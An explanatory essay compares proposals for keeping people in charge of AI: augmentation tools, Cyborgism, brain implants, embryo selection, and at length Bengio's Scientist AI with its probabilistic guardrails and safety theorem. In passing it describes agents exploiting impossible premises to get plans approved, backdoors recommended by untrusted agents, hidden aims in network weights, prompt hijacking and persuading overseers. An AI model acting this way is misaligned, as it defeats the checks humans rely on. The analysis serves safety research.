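When the font tool emboldens a capital A, it lowers the crossbar and thickens the outer strokes faster than the inner ones, as professional designers do. A simple program that thickened every edge would quickly fill in the hole in the letter. The network learned its approach from the fonts without anyone programming it, and the tool lets an amateur use it directly.

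The tool was crude. Many of its fonts lost the tail of the capital Q, and strong bolding made the edges rough. Other researchers had built a control that adds a smile to a picture of a face, but it also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. This fault matters more for anyone who hopes to think with such tools, because a person who absorbs a tool's operations into her thinking also absorbs their errors and will have trouble noticing them. Carter and Nielsen wrote that careful auditing can find errors like this, but that nobody yet knew how to make the audits exhaustive.

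Carter and Nielsen reported no measurements of whether users of the font tool come to think differently. Their proposed long-term test was whether artists develop new styles with such tools and scientists understand things they otherwise could not. Bret Victor, an interface designer who read a draft, told them in a November 2017 email that he opposed it. He also doubted their historical claim, which stayed in the published essay, that augmentation and AI had competed for money and talent. He couldn't offhand think of a researcher torn between the two or of funding diverted from one to the other.

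Carter and Nielsen, like Licklider, accepted that machines may eventually exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. But they argued that learning to think in new ways would still be worthwhile for its own sake, just as people enjoy learning chess although machines play it better. That is a good reason to keep building such tools, but it gives people no protection from the machines.

### Cyborgism

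In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus applied a similar idea to AI safety in *Cyborgism*, a proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong. They wanted to speed up alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) by giving researchers better control of language models, without handing the research over to an autonomous agent.

The method relies on models trained only to predict text. An interface called Loom uses the model to generate several continuations of a passage. The researcher picks one, edits it if she likes, and generates more from that point. She can also go back to any earlier branch. In Ashby's terms, the model generates and the person selects. The reason for using the model this way is that the long-term aim stays with the researcher. The model supplies variety and knowledge, and no program around it supplies a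 goal.

A method that makes alignment researchers more productive would also help people trying to make AI more powerful, and Kees and Janus acknowledged this risk. Secrecy could reduce the risk for a while, but a useful way of working with a widely available model is hard to keep secret.

Later that month, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar published *Cyborg Periods* on the same forum. They argued that each field goes through its own transition, in which people at first do best alone, then people and AI do best together, and finally AI does best alone. This applies Licklider's interim to each field separately, so the order of the transitions matters. Cyborg research helps most if alignment research gets a long period of joint work before AI can do dangerous things alone. If alignment is among the last fields in which AI becomes useful, the help will come nearly too late.

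### Brain-computer interfaces

In his undated slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the technologist Trent McConaghy goes further than proposing better tools. He rejects the usual responses to AI risk. He argues that people are too gullible to keep a superintelligence locked up, that there is no way to slow AI down, and that users will always find ways around safety measures added to a finished model. He therefore wants people to have a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware that would let human minds keep up with AI. He doubts that anyone can align something a thousand times smarter than people, and proposes to "start with 1x", that is, with a person.

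McConaghy describes a sequence, without dates, that begins with products that already exist, such as smart glasses, eye-tracking and headphones that read brain signals to help with focus. Next come messages sent by thinking and recordings that serve as a perfect memory. The larger gain would come from a "co-brain" of computer chips with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological one. The connection between brain and chips is too slow for this, so he expects people to move on to implants, or to optogenetics, which uses light to control nerve cells. Consumers would demand these technologies, and if Western governments refused permission, smaller countries would go first. The chips would come to do more of the thinking than the brain, then nearly all of it, and finally all of it, without the brain.

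Clinical trials on this path are still at an early stage. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, implanted 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech in a man with motor neurone disease. When he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into text at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Because they could also pick up some words that participants had not been asked to imagine, they tested a mental password that kept the decoder off until the person thought of it.

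These are remarkable results for people who cannot speak. For a healthy person, a keyboard is still faster than Card's device and needs no surgery. Both devices only read signals from the brain, whereas McConaghy's co-brain needs fast data transfer in both directions.

McConaghy's safety argument has a problem that better hardware would not solve. The person he starts with may well be aligned with herself, but the chips would run software, presumably AI trained by much the same methods as other AI. If the chips have 100 times her brain's computing power, the part he has reason to think is aligned would supply about 1% of the total. He answers that "it's all still you", as a bicycle becomes part of its rider, but a bicycle does none of its rider's thinking.

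### Smarter people before smarter machines

Some people who expect superintelligence to go badly want human intelligence to rise first. Yudkowsky has called for halting AI development and using the time to make some people considerably smarter. The reasoning is that we may get only one attempt at alignment, so somebody has to recognize a flawed solution before anyone relies on it. Today's researchers cannot agree on which solutions are flawed, and smarter people might do better. Enhanced humans would also start with human feelings and attachments, which nobody knows how to guarantee in a machine.

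Ashby thought that looking for cleverer people repeated the Roman's mistake. He pointed out that few people score above 150 on IQ tests and none above 200. Advocates of enhancement reply that genetics could extend the range.

Choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilization is the simplest method to calculate. Carl Shulman and Bostrom did so in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among embryos of the same parents with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is

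1.54 × 7.5 × r ≈ 11.5 × r points,

where r is the correlation between the genetic prediction and the true genetic value. A perfect predictor would give 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors of the time, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.2. In theory, repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory could add far more. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit for five rounds at 65 points, though this would require growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells.

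All such methods are also slow because the children have to grow up. A child born in 2027 would not be doing research much before 2050. If superintelligence arrives in five years, as Buterin thinks it might, embryo selection would come too late to help. Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait, but would require changing many genes at once in the cells of a living brain, and some of the genes that matter may do their work before birth. Biological enhancement is therefore hardly a strategy on its own, since it would work only if somebody first achieved a long halt to AI.

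Greater intelligence might also not be enough. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they believed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. A few years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. These were some of the best scientists alive. Smarter people would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but with superintelligence they might have to make none.

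### What Buterin takes, and what augmentation leaves out

Buterin's AI Photoshop is similar to the font tool, since in both a person works on a draft together with a model. Buterin cares most about how often the person can correct the model, whereas Carter and Nielsen care about whether the person gains new ways of thinking. Someone could correct an image generator fifty times without gaining any. Like the people who want to change the brain, Buterin favors brain-computer interfaces and, much later, biological changes and uploading. But he wants people and machines to develop together, so he does not propose delaying AI until people are more intelligent.

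Neither kind of augmentation was designed to address misalignment. Licklider complained that when a computer of his day encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen, the whole process stopped until they intervened. He wanted to remove this inconvenience, but stopping was also a safety feature. A trained model produces some answer to any input instead of stopping, and neither its user nor its maker can tell in advance what the answer will be. A better interface lets a person notice the model's mistakes sooner but doesn't make them less likely.

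Augmentation also doesn't make its users' purposes good. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of reality can be used for harm as well as benefit. A biologist who learns how a virus evades the immune system can use the knowledge to build a gene therapy or a weapon. Augmentation aims to raise people's understanding, so success would bring dangerous discoveries sooner, along with useful ones. Defences against the dangerous ones often depend on laws, building codes and public health systems, which Nielsen thinks change more slowly than technology. A mech suit or a brain implant would speed up individuals, but institutions would still have to catch up.

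## Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to train AI models to explain the world without preferring any particular future. This changes the model itself, whereas a better interface only helps a person notice its mistakes. His group described the design in February 2025. He then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it, and his group published a formal argument for the design's safety in July 2026.

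### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent she is. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness involves preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort items into two classes by ordinary statistical fit has no preference between them, but gains one if its trainers count one class twice as heavily.

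Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to threaten human control, so taking away any one of them would remove most of the risk. A system that knows only how to drive a car lacks general intelligence, which is why they think such narrow agents might be safe enough. They want the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, so they remove its goal-directedness and, in case that fails, limit its affordances too. It can only give probabilities, and its data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each question, which leaves it nothing to choose. It also keeps no memory between questions, because an agent needs some lasting record of its goal and circumstances.

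For example, a cautious system should treat a missed explosion as worse than a false alarm, but training the network to do so would give it a preference. Bengio's design instead sets the cautious threshold outside the network, where people can see and change it.

### Averaging over theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each made of statements about what causes what. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories. The paper describes this without equations, but the rule is standard in Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence should revise:

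P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(y | x, T)

Here x is a question with its context, y is a possible answer, D is the data and T is a theory. P(T | D) is the probability of theory T given the data. P(y | x, T) is the probability that y is the right answer to x if T is true. Σ_T means adding up over all theories, and the total, P(y | x, D), is the probability the system reports.

The weight of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to P(T) × P(D | T). P(T), called the prior, is the theory's weight before any data come in, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. P(D | T) is how probable the theory makes the data. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and reaches equal weight only if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable as the rival does.

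Splitting the system into a world model and an inference machine could also reduce the amount of real data it needs. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules, which were far more varied than records of expert play. Bengio and colleagues hope the world model could likewise generate artificial examples for the inference machine to train on, as many as computing power allows. The system would then need only enough real observations to find good theories, and more computing power would make it better at applying them.

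### A guardrail, worked through

A guardrail is a separate system that estimates the probability that an AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold. For example, an agent that runs a chemical plant might propose heating a reactor when three theories differ on what a by-product will do.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of an explosion if true | Contribution |
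|---|---|---|---|
| The by-product breaks down harmlessly | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It builds up slowly | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It reacts with the reactor's lining | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
| Average over the theories | | | 0.0332 |

The average risk is about 3.3%, so a 1% limit blocks the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the agent proceed. Ordinary training often produces such a system, because a network that assigns all its probability to one good explanation can score as well as one that spreads it over several.

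About nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from a theory that is probably false. Averaging is meant to take such theories into account, but it makes the decision sensitive to small weights. If the third theory were given a weight of 1% instead of 5%, the average would fall just below the limit and the action would pass. Small weights are also the hardest to check, since an error in one rarely shows up in everyday predictions.

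Bengio and colleagues apply the same method to ambiguous instructions. The guardrail considers the plausible readings of a safety rule as well as the plausible facts, and they suggest it could block an action that looks harmful on even one reasonable reading. This is stricter than averaging. If the third theory gave a 10% chance of an explosion, the average would be 0.8% and the action would pass, but a guardrail that checked each plausible theory separately would block it.

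The guardrail should also reject questions with impossible premises. The probability of y given x is the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and training does not favour any answer. A clever agent might look for such premises to get its plans approved. For similar reasons, Bengio and his colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

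### Science and superintelligence

The 2025 paper proposes using the Scientist AI to guard other AIs and to speed up science. In scientific research, it would hold several competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. In the chemical plant, weighing the by-product might give the same result under all three theories, whereas examining a sample of the lining could rule out the third. People would run the experiment, add the result to the data, and repeat the cycle.

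Suggesting experiments is the use of Scientist AI that comes closest to goal-directedness, because the system picks experiments for their effect on how much people learn. It might suggest tampering with an instrument because that gives the most impressive results. The proposed safeguards are to phrase the question so that tampering doesn't count, and to screen every suggested experiment with a guardrail.

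The remaining use of the Scientist AI is to help human scientists research whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. An untrusted agent would be a poor adviser on this because it could recommend code with an undetected backdoor. Bengio and colleagues' main reason for wanting a safe superintelligent agent is that people might need it for defence if someone else released a dangerous one.

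### Telling a claim from a fact

All of these uses depend on the system answering honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how to train for honesty and why they expect the result to be safe. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the data, the starting assumptions and the type of model, and not on what the answers might achieve, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

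Because a text predictor picks up the lies and mistakes in its training text, the 2026 method rewrites the data before training, which the group calls contextualization. A sentence from a website becomes a record that a named source made the statement on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter as plain facts. In one example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

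The predictor must then explain why the statements in the data were made. For every claim X, the design requires it to consider the truth of X as one possible cause of someone's saying X, and to give X a probability. Training adjusts the network through that probability even without a label for whether X is true. It should favor facts over other explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a drug works, that explains trial reports, doctors' letters and patients' comments in several languages. People can later ask the system how probable X is, instead of what someone would write about it.

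Contextualization might also help against hidden commands like the one that hijacked the OpenClaw agent, because the predictor would receive a command on a web page as a record that the page contained certain words. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker could still corrupt the training data or the program that rewrites it.

The weak point is that the network might learn a slightly different meaning for "X is true", such as "a careful person would say X", which would fit most of the records just as well. Measurements and proofs would reveal the difference on subjects where they exist, but on many subjects almost all the data are claims. The group treats the intended meaning as an assumption that experiments must check. It suggests tests such as asking the same question in paraphrase and translation, or comparing the answers to "Is X true?" and "Did someone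 say X?"

### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out training on people's approval, because that rewards an answer for its effect on a reader. Less obviously, it also rules out choosing between versions of a predictor by their accuracy after release. Suppose a company releases two versions of a program that predicts share prices and keeps the more accurate one. If one version's forecasts frighten investors into making them come true, the company keeps that version and has unintentionally selected for influence. Under the 2026 rules, developers may compare versions only by measures calculated from a fixed set of data.

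The predictor can still forecast consequences. Training penalizes it for misjudging how likely an explosion is, but not if an explosion happens. Developers can include what happened after release in the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. However, the rule against penalizing the predictor for outcomes will be hard to keep from one generation to the next, because a company will tend to drop a design whose answers customers disliked.

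For the formal version, Bengio and colleagues consider ways of relabelling the future, written σ, that leave the past alone and preserve the probabilities that the system started with. A predictor Q is invariant if, for every such relabelling,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

An invariant predictor gives the same probability when the futures are relabelled in both the question and the answer. In the paper's example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the published probability of a step to the right affects which way it goes. Because the set-up is symmetrical around zero, a predictor that pushes the point right at −3 must push it left equally hard at 3. It therefore cannot steer the point to 5, which would require pushing right from both places.

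It could, however, steer the point to zero, because reflection doesn't move zero. The group acknowledges this gap and says the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. A random walk has an obvious mirror image, but the mirror image of an AI's escape from its developers is much less clear. The group also requires invariance only of the training process, since a half-trained network will almost certainly not be invariant, and concedes that outsiders would find even that hard to certify.

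### The argument for safety

The 2026 paper adds a guardrail that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. People specify a harm in advance, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of that harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount α or more, where p is the harm's probability. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The guardrail is therefore strict about answers that make a rare disaster more likely and lenient about those that add to an already large risk. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and the group acknowledges that some situations would need a separate analysis.

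The argument runs as follows:

1. Training minimizes a score, called the loss, that reaches zero only when the predictor gives exactly the ideal averaged probabilities.
2. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use.
3. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
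4. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.
5. At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

The last step combines the bands. If the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. This conclusion is only as good as the reasons for thinking C and R are small. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a million, but if C is 100 million, the limit is 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

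They expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any training signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if some feature that improves accuracy were also correlated with danger. They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail monitoring a mental health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

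That figure holds only if the mistakes are independent, which the theorem does not assume. A single misconception, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once, and the share would then be closer to 1%. This could happen without the network having a hidden goal. An appendix to the paper acknowledges more generally that dangerous predictors may be common if harmful errors barely affect the loss. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The search would also be hard, because a network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as a trained one.

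Small risks can also add up. Suppose the limit α is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. The guardrail approves every answer, but if the effects accumulate, a 0.1% chance of harm becomes about 13%. The group therefore has to assume that even the ideal predictor would stay within the limit over a whole period of use, and it leaves ways of ensuring this, such as a running risk budget, to later work.

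LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That is a fair summary if the conditions include small values of C and R, which nobody has measured. LawZero also claims that accuracy and safety don't trade off. This is true within the argument, because training moves the predictor towards an ideal that the group assumes to be safe. It doesn't show that the method can match the accuracy of systems trained in the usual way, which the group argues is possible in principle but has not tested.

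The argument covers only a predictor that develops harmful aims of its own. It leaves out people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, isolated honest errors, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also measures safety against the ideal predictor's estimates, not the truth. If the data contain no sign that the by-product is explosive, the ideal predictor will approve heating the reactor, and so will a perfect copy of it. People must also decide which harms to name, which the group calls an important and very difficult question and leaves unresolved.

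### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money, and that they will rush if they read a forecast above 20%. Then a forecast of either 2% or 90% would be correct once published. A system optimized only for accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would determine whether the bank's chance of failing was 2% or 90%.

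The 2025 paper proposes asking for the probability on the assumption that nobody sees the forecast. That gives 2%, and the system has no choice to make. But the 2% describes a world in which the forecast doesn't exist, so it is little help to someone who wants to know what will happen if she publishes it.

The 2026 version trains the predictor to say what would follow from publishing any given number. The program around it then looks for a number q that satisfies

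q = P(y | x, the system publishes q).

When several forecasts would each remain accurate after people react to them, the program chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast would remain accurate. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam exceeds 50%, and crowd onto it otherwise, every forecast may prove wrong. The program then uses the forecast that comes closest to being accurate.

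The surrounding program now makes the choice, selecting an output for its effect on the world, so the whole system is goal-directed to that extent. This is an improvement because the preference is in a rule that people wrote and can read, and the trained network doesn't influence it.

### Agency inside a strong predictor

Yudkowsky argued years ago that a superintelligent oracle needs goals to decide what to think about. In the 2026 design, a network called the Explainer makes this decision. It proposes statements worth considering before the predictor answers, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and averaging over several sets of statements improves the answer.

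Bengio in effect replies that a system can seek better explanations without having any preference about the world outside the computer. This is a plausible description of what the training rewards. It is less reassuring about what the network learns, because the video game agent that ran to the end of the level also learned an aim that its trainers never intended.

The 2025 paper offers two further reasons to expect no hidden agenda. A theory that contained one would be longer, so it would start with a much lower probability. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. But the penalty for length applies to the theories the system considers, not to the network that evaluates them, so only the competition for computing power would work against an aim hidden in the network's own weights.

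Having no memory between questions makes a long scheme harder to carry out, but a network with a fixed aim could still pursue that aim in the same way in every answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an aim would either appear in the Explainer's written reasoning, where people can read it, or cause a pattern of wrong answers that raises the loss. They admit that a network might hold knowledge that it cannot put into words, so its written reasoning may be incomplete. In that case they rely on the theorem, which limits the chance of a dangerous predictor whatever the cause, but only to the extent that C and R are small.

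### The price of inference

Nobody can do the averaging exactly. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is harder, because one must consider sprinklers, melting snow and every other possible cause in every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes. The Scientist AI would therefore use a neural network that learns to approximate the result, doing most of the computing during training.

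The approximation may be slightly wrong about a theory the system has found, or the system may miss an important theory entirely. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. A climber can guess where the next peak might be from the ones she knows, but she can't be sure she has found them all without visiting every spot.

In the chemical plant example, suppose the system never generates the theory about the lining. The other two weights grow to about 0.74 and 0.26 to keep the total at 1, the average risk falls to about 0.3%, and the guardrail approves an action it should have blocked. A margin of error around the estimate would help with slight inaccuracies, and the 2025 paper recommends a stricter limit when the margin is wide. The margin would not help here, because the calculation does not include the missing theory.

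They propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. It would then overlook little that people already know about, but a superhuman agent might exploit something no human has thought of. To cover this case, they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so a more capable agent takes more resources to guard.

Exactness may not be necessary, however. The equations of quantum physics describe large molecules in principle, but using them directly takes too much calculation, so chemists use approximations that work well within limits. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to make similar compromises. They also stress that its answers approach the ideal as computing power grows, whereas some current models have become more prone to deception with more training. This guarantee applies only in the limit, and the 2026 paper leaves to future work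 the calculation of how much computing would make a guardrail accurate enough to trust with a reactor.

### What LawZero has built so far

The plan has a short-term and a long-term version, so that something is ready if dangerous agents arrive early. In the short term, Bengio's group would adapt existing language models into guardrails that explain their estimates, though it acknowledges that these guardrails would not be perfectly reliable. The long-term Scientist AI would be trained from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people may already have picked up human aims.

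There is little evidence that the full version can work. When the 2025 paper appeared, researchers had used its proposed methods for finding theories only in specialized fields, with much smaller networks than the leading AI companies use. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it, and leaves its main assumptions to be tested in later experiments.

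One study on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes add such disturbances during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might recognize that it is in training. This is relevant to the danger of a model that behaves well only under scrutiny, but the study didn't test a Scientist AI.

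LawZero is small. According to Wikipedia's *LawZero*, Bengio founded it on 3 June 2025 and it has about 30 employees. Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’* reported nearly $30 million in donations from the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Building a large model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, and LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated some. LawZero said this would be essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale, which suggests that most of this work still lay ahead.

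LawZero emphasizes AI that isn't an agent, but it says its current research is heading towards agentic extensions of the predictor. The 2025 paper had already suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with guardrails, would be a good starting point for designing a safer general agent. The predictor would supply the knowledge, and separate code that people can audit would supply the goal and take the actions. The 2026 argument doesn't cover such agents, and Bengio and colleagues list a safety case for them as future work.

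## Who stays in charge under each proposal

Suppose a national health agency has to respond to a new respiratory virus. It needs to forecast the spread, design a vaccine, run a clinical trial, and plan how to distribute the first two million doses among forty million people. A very capable AI agent might do all of this from a single instruction. Each of the four proposals would divide the work differently.

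### The same outbreak, four ways

With mech suits, each staff member would steer an AI. An epidemiologist would watch a forecast as it developed and correct its assumptions about school closures. A vaccine designer would reject some candidates and ask for variations on others. The director would set the overall goal and personally approve anything irreversible, such as the first injection of a volunteer. According to Coinlive's summary, Buterin's January 2025 proposal would hold users, the companies that provide AI to them, and AI developers responsible for harm.

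Buterin's own plan for responding to a plague depends less on any agency. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he imagined a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and that each patient passes to 18 others. Governments, international bodies and hobbyists would look for it in wastewater and social media posts, using open tools so that no government could hide an outbreak. Air filters and ultraviolet light might reduce the number of people each patient infects to nine or fewer. An epidemic grows as long as that number is above one, so people would also need vaccines, which Buterin hopes small printers could make in every village. Most of this needs nobody's permission, but a village can't run a large clinical trial, and somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough.

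In his March 2026 talk, Buterin suggested a way for large groups to make such decisions. Each member would have an AI model, which he called a shadow, to stand in for her. The shadows would examine secret information inside a sealed computation and release only a decision. A thousand citizens could then judge the trial without anyone reading the patients' records. This would spread power widely, but a citizen couldn't correct her shadow's reasoning about records she isn't allowed to see, so she would be far from the decision by Buterin's own standard of feedback distance.

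With comprehensive AI services, the agency would split the job into tasks and commission each separately. A forecasting service might get one day and a fixed amount of computing power to estimate infections over the next two months. Other services would design vaccines, organize the trial and plan deliveries, and each would stop when it had delivered its result. Drexler distinguishes between participating in work, guiding it and monitoring it, and thinks people can give up much of the participation without giving up control. Agency staff would define the tasks, compare results from competing providers and decide which to use. In a later version of the idea, which he calls the open agency model, some systems propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose among them.

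Mistakes could still arise between the tasks. Suppose the forecasting service predicts a peak in eight weeks, give or take three, and the delivery service plans for exactly eight. Doses would reach some cities too late, even though both services had done what the agency asked. Someone at the agency has to be responsible for how the tasks fit together, which is harder to judge than any single task.

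A Scientist AI would estimate how far the virus would spread if schools closed, how likely each vaccine design was to work, and which trial would be most informative. People would run the trial and decide who should get the first doses. The system's training data would record moral opinions only as claims that somebody made, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it would find moral truth. It might tell the director that vaccinating the elderly first would save 3,000 more lives than vaccinating nurses first, and she would have to decide whether that was reason enough to do so.

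The guardrail could also withhold an answer, such as a description of the virus's proteins that would help someone make it deadlier. Bengio and colleagues say the system could pass doubtful cases to people. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, leave it to humans to define the goals, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval, but they don't say which humans. In an epidemic, the agency, the government and the system's maker could all claim the right to define these.

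Augmentation would make the agency's scientists more capable. Engelbart's approach would change their tools, notation, methods and training together, and would have to start years before the outbreak. The staff would do the forecasting and design themselves, with software that showed the effect of each assumption as they changed it, so responsibility would be as clear as it is now.

| Proposal | Sets the goal | Does the work | Can stop it | Answerable for harm |
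|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mech suits | The user | The user and her AI together | The user, at any time | The user, the AI's provider and its developer |
| Comprehensive AI services | The agency, task by task | Many AI services | The agency, or the limit on a task's time and budget | The agency for the task, the provider for the service |
| Scientist AI | The agency | The AI predicts and people act | The people who act, or the guardrail | Whoever acts on the predictions, and whoever set the guardrail's limits |
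| Augmentation | The person | The person, with better tools or abilities | The person | The person |

The last column is partly an inference from how each design divides the work.

People set the goal under all four proposals, so they differ mainly in what a person must be able to do afterwards. The wearer of a mech suit has to keep up with the work as it happens. Under Drexler's comprehensive AI services, people have to specify tasks well and recognize a good result. The reader of a Scientist AI's predictions has to choose between the futures it describes. An augmented scientist has to understand the problem herself.

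### When the person in charge means harm

Suppose the director wants the vaccine to reach the regions that vote for her party and run out elsewhere. Today she would need planners, warehouse managers, drivers and nurses to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

Buterin has written that war is currently subject to this kind of check, because a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. With a robot army, he could get drunk, take offence at something online and launch an invasion in a single evening. Nielsen said he had largely missed this point, and agreed that wars, especially long ones, have always needed some political legitimacy.

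Mech suits could remove the same check from the agency, even though they keep a person in control of every AI. If the suits let five people do the work of five hundred, the director needs only four willing colleagues. Buterin answers that people outside the agency would also have suits, along with open data. They could then count cases and doses, which would help against a director who hid an outbreak or cheated some regions of vaccine. Suits and open data would help much less against a biologist who used her suit to make the virus deadlier, since the harm would be done by the time anyone noticed.

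Drexler's services would leave a list of tasks that an auditor could read, but splitting a project into tasks also hides its purpose. A service asked to grow a virus in a certain kind of cell would do the same work for a vaccine as for a weapon, and would have no reason to object. Drexler proposes using AI systems as critics to prevent other AIs from colluding. These critics look for flaws in a proposal and keep no memory of earlier exchanges. They could object to the director's plan only if she let them see all of it. Drexler lists helping bad actors among the risks of his own model.

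Because of its guardrail, Scientist AI is the only one of the four proposals with refusal built into the design. The guardrail would work against an ordinary member of staff, but less well against the people who run the system, because they choose the list of harms and the threshold and could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into its next question, which takes little skill compared with building the system. They expect that hostile actors might do this, and note that some people would welcome superintelligent machines replacing humanity.

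Someone could even misuse the system without altering it. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that people might engineer the data or the starting assumptions so that honest predictions lead to harm. If the director removed every report of a vaccine's side effects from the data, the system would correctly calculate a low risk from what remained, and the guardrail would approve the vaccine. The safety argument assumes that whoever assembles the data does so neutrally, so users must place a good deal of trust in people they may never meet.

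Intelligence augmentation offers no protection against a malicious person, because it would make her better at whatever she chose to do. But she would still need a laboratory and colleagues, at least until her tools could replace them.

### When the system understands far more than the person

Buterin doubts that legal authority gives much control over someone far more intelligent. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether, given plenty of time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. His instinctive answer is a strong yes, though he has not tested it.

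In this analogy, a child represents people and an adult represents a superintelligent AI. The child has the final say on everything, but much of what she knows about a document she is asked to sign comes from the adult who wants her to sign it. Requiring her approval at every step wouldn't protect her, because the adult could explain each step so that it seemed reasonable.

Nielsen thinks Buterin's argument has some truth in it but applies more narrowly than it seems to. Chess programs are far better than people at a very competitive game, yet people still run chess, and the programs show no sign of taking over the world championship.

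The chess example shows that greater skill doesn't automatically bring control, but chess programs don't talk to the organizers and have no aims beyond the game. People also keep the championship for humans because they want to watch humans play, and they lose nothing if a program would have found better moves. In an epidemic, ignoring the better forecast leads to deaths, so the director would have a strong reason to follow the system even if it never tried to persuade her.

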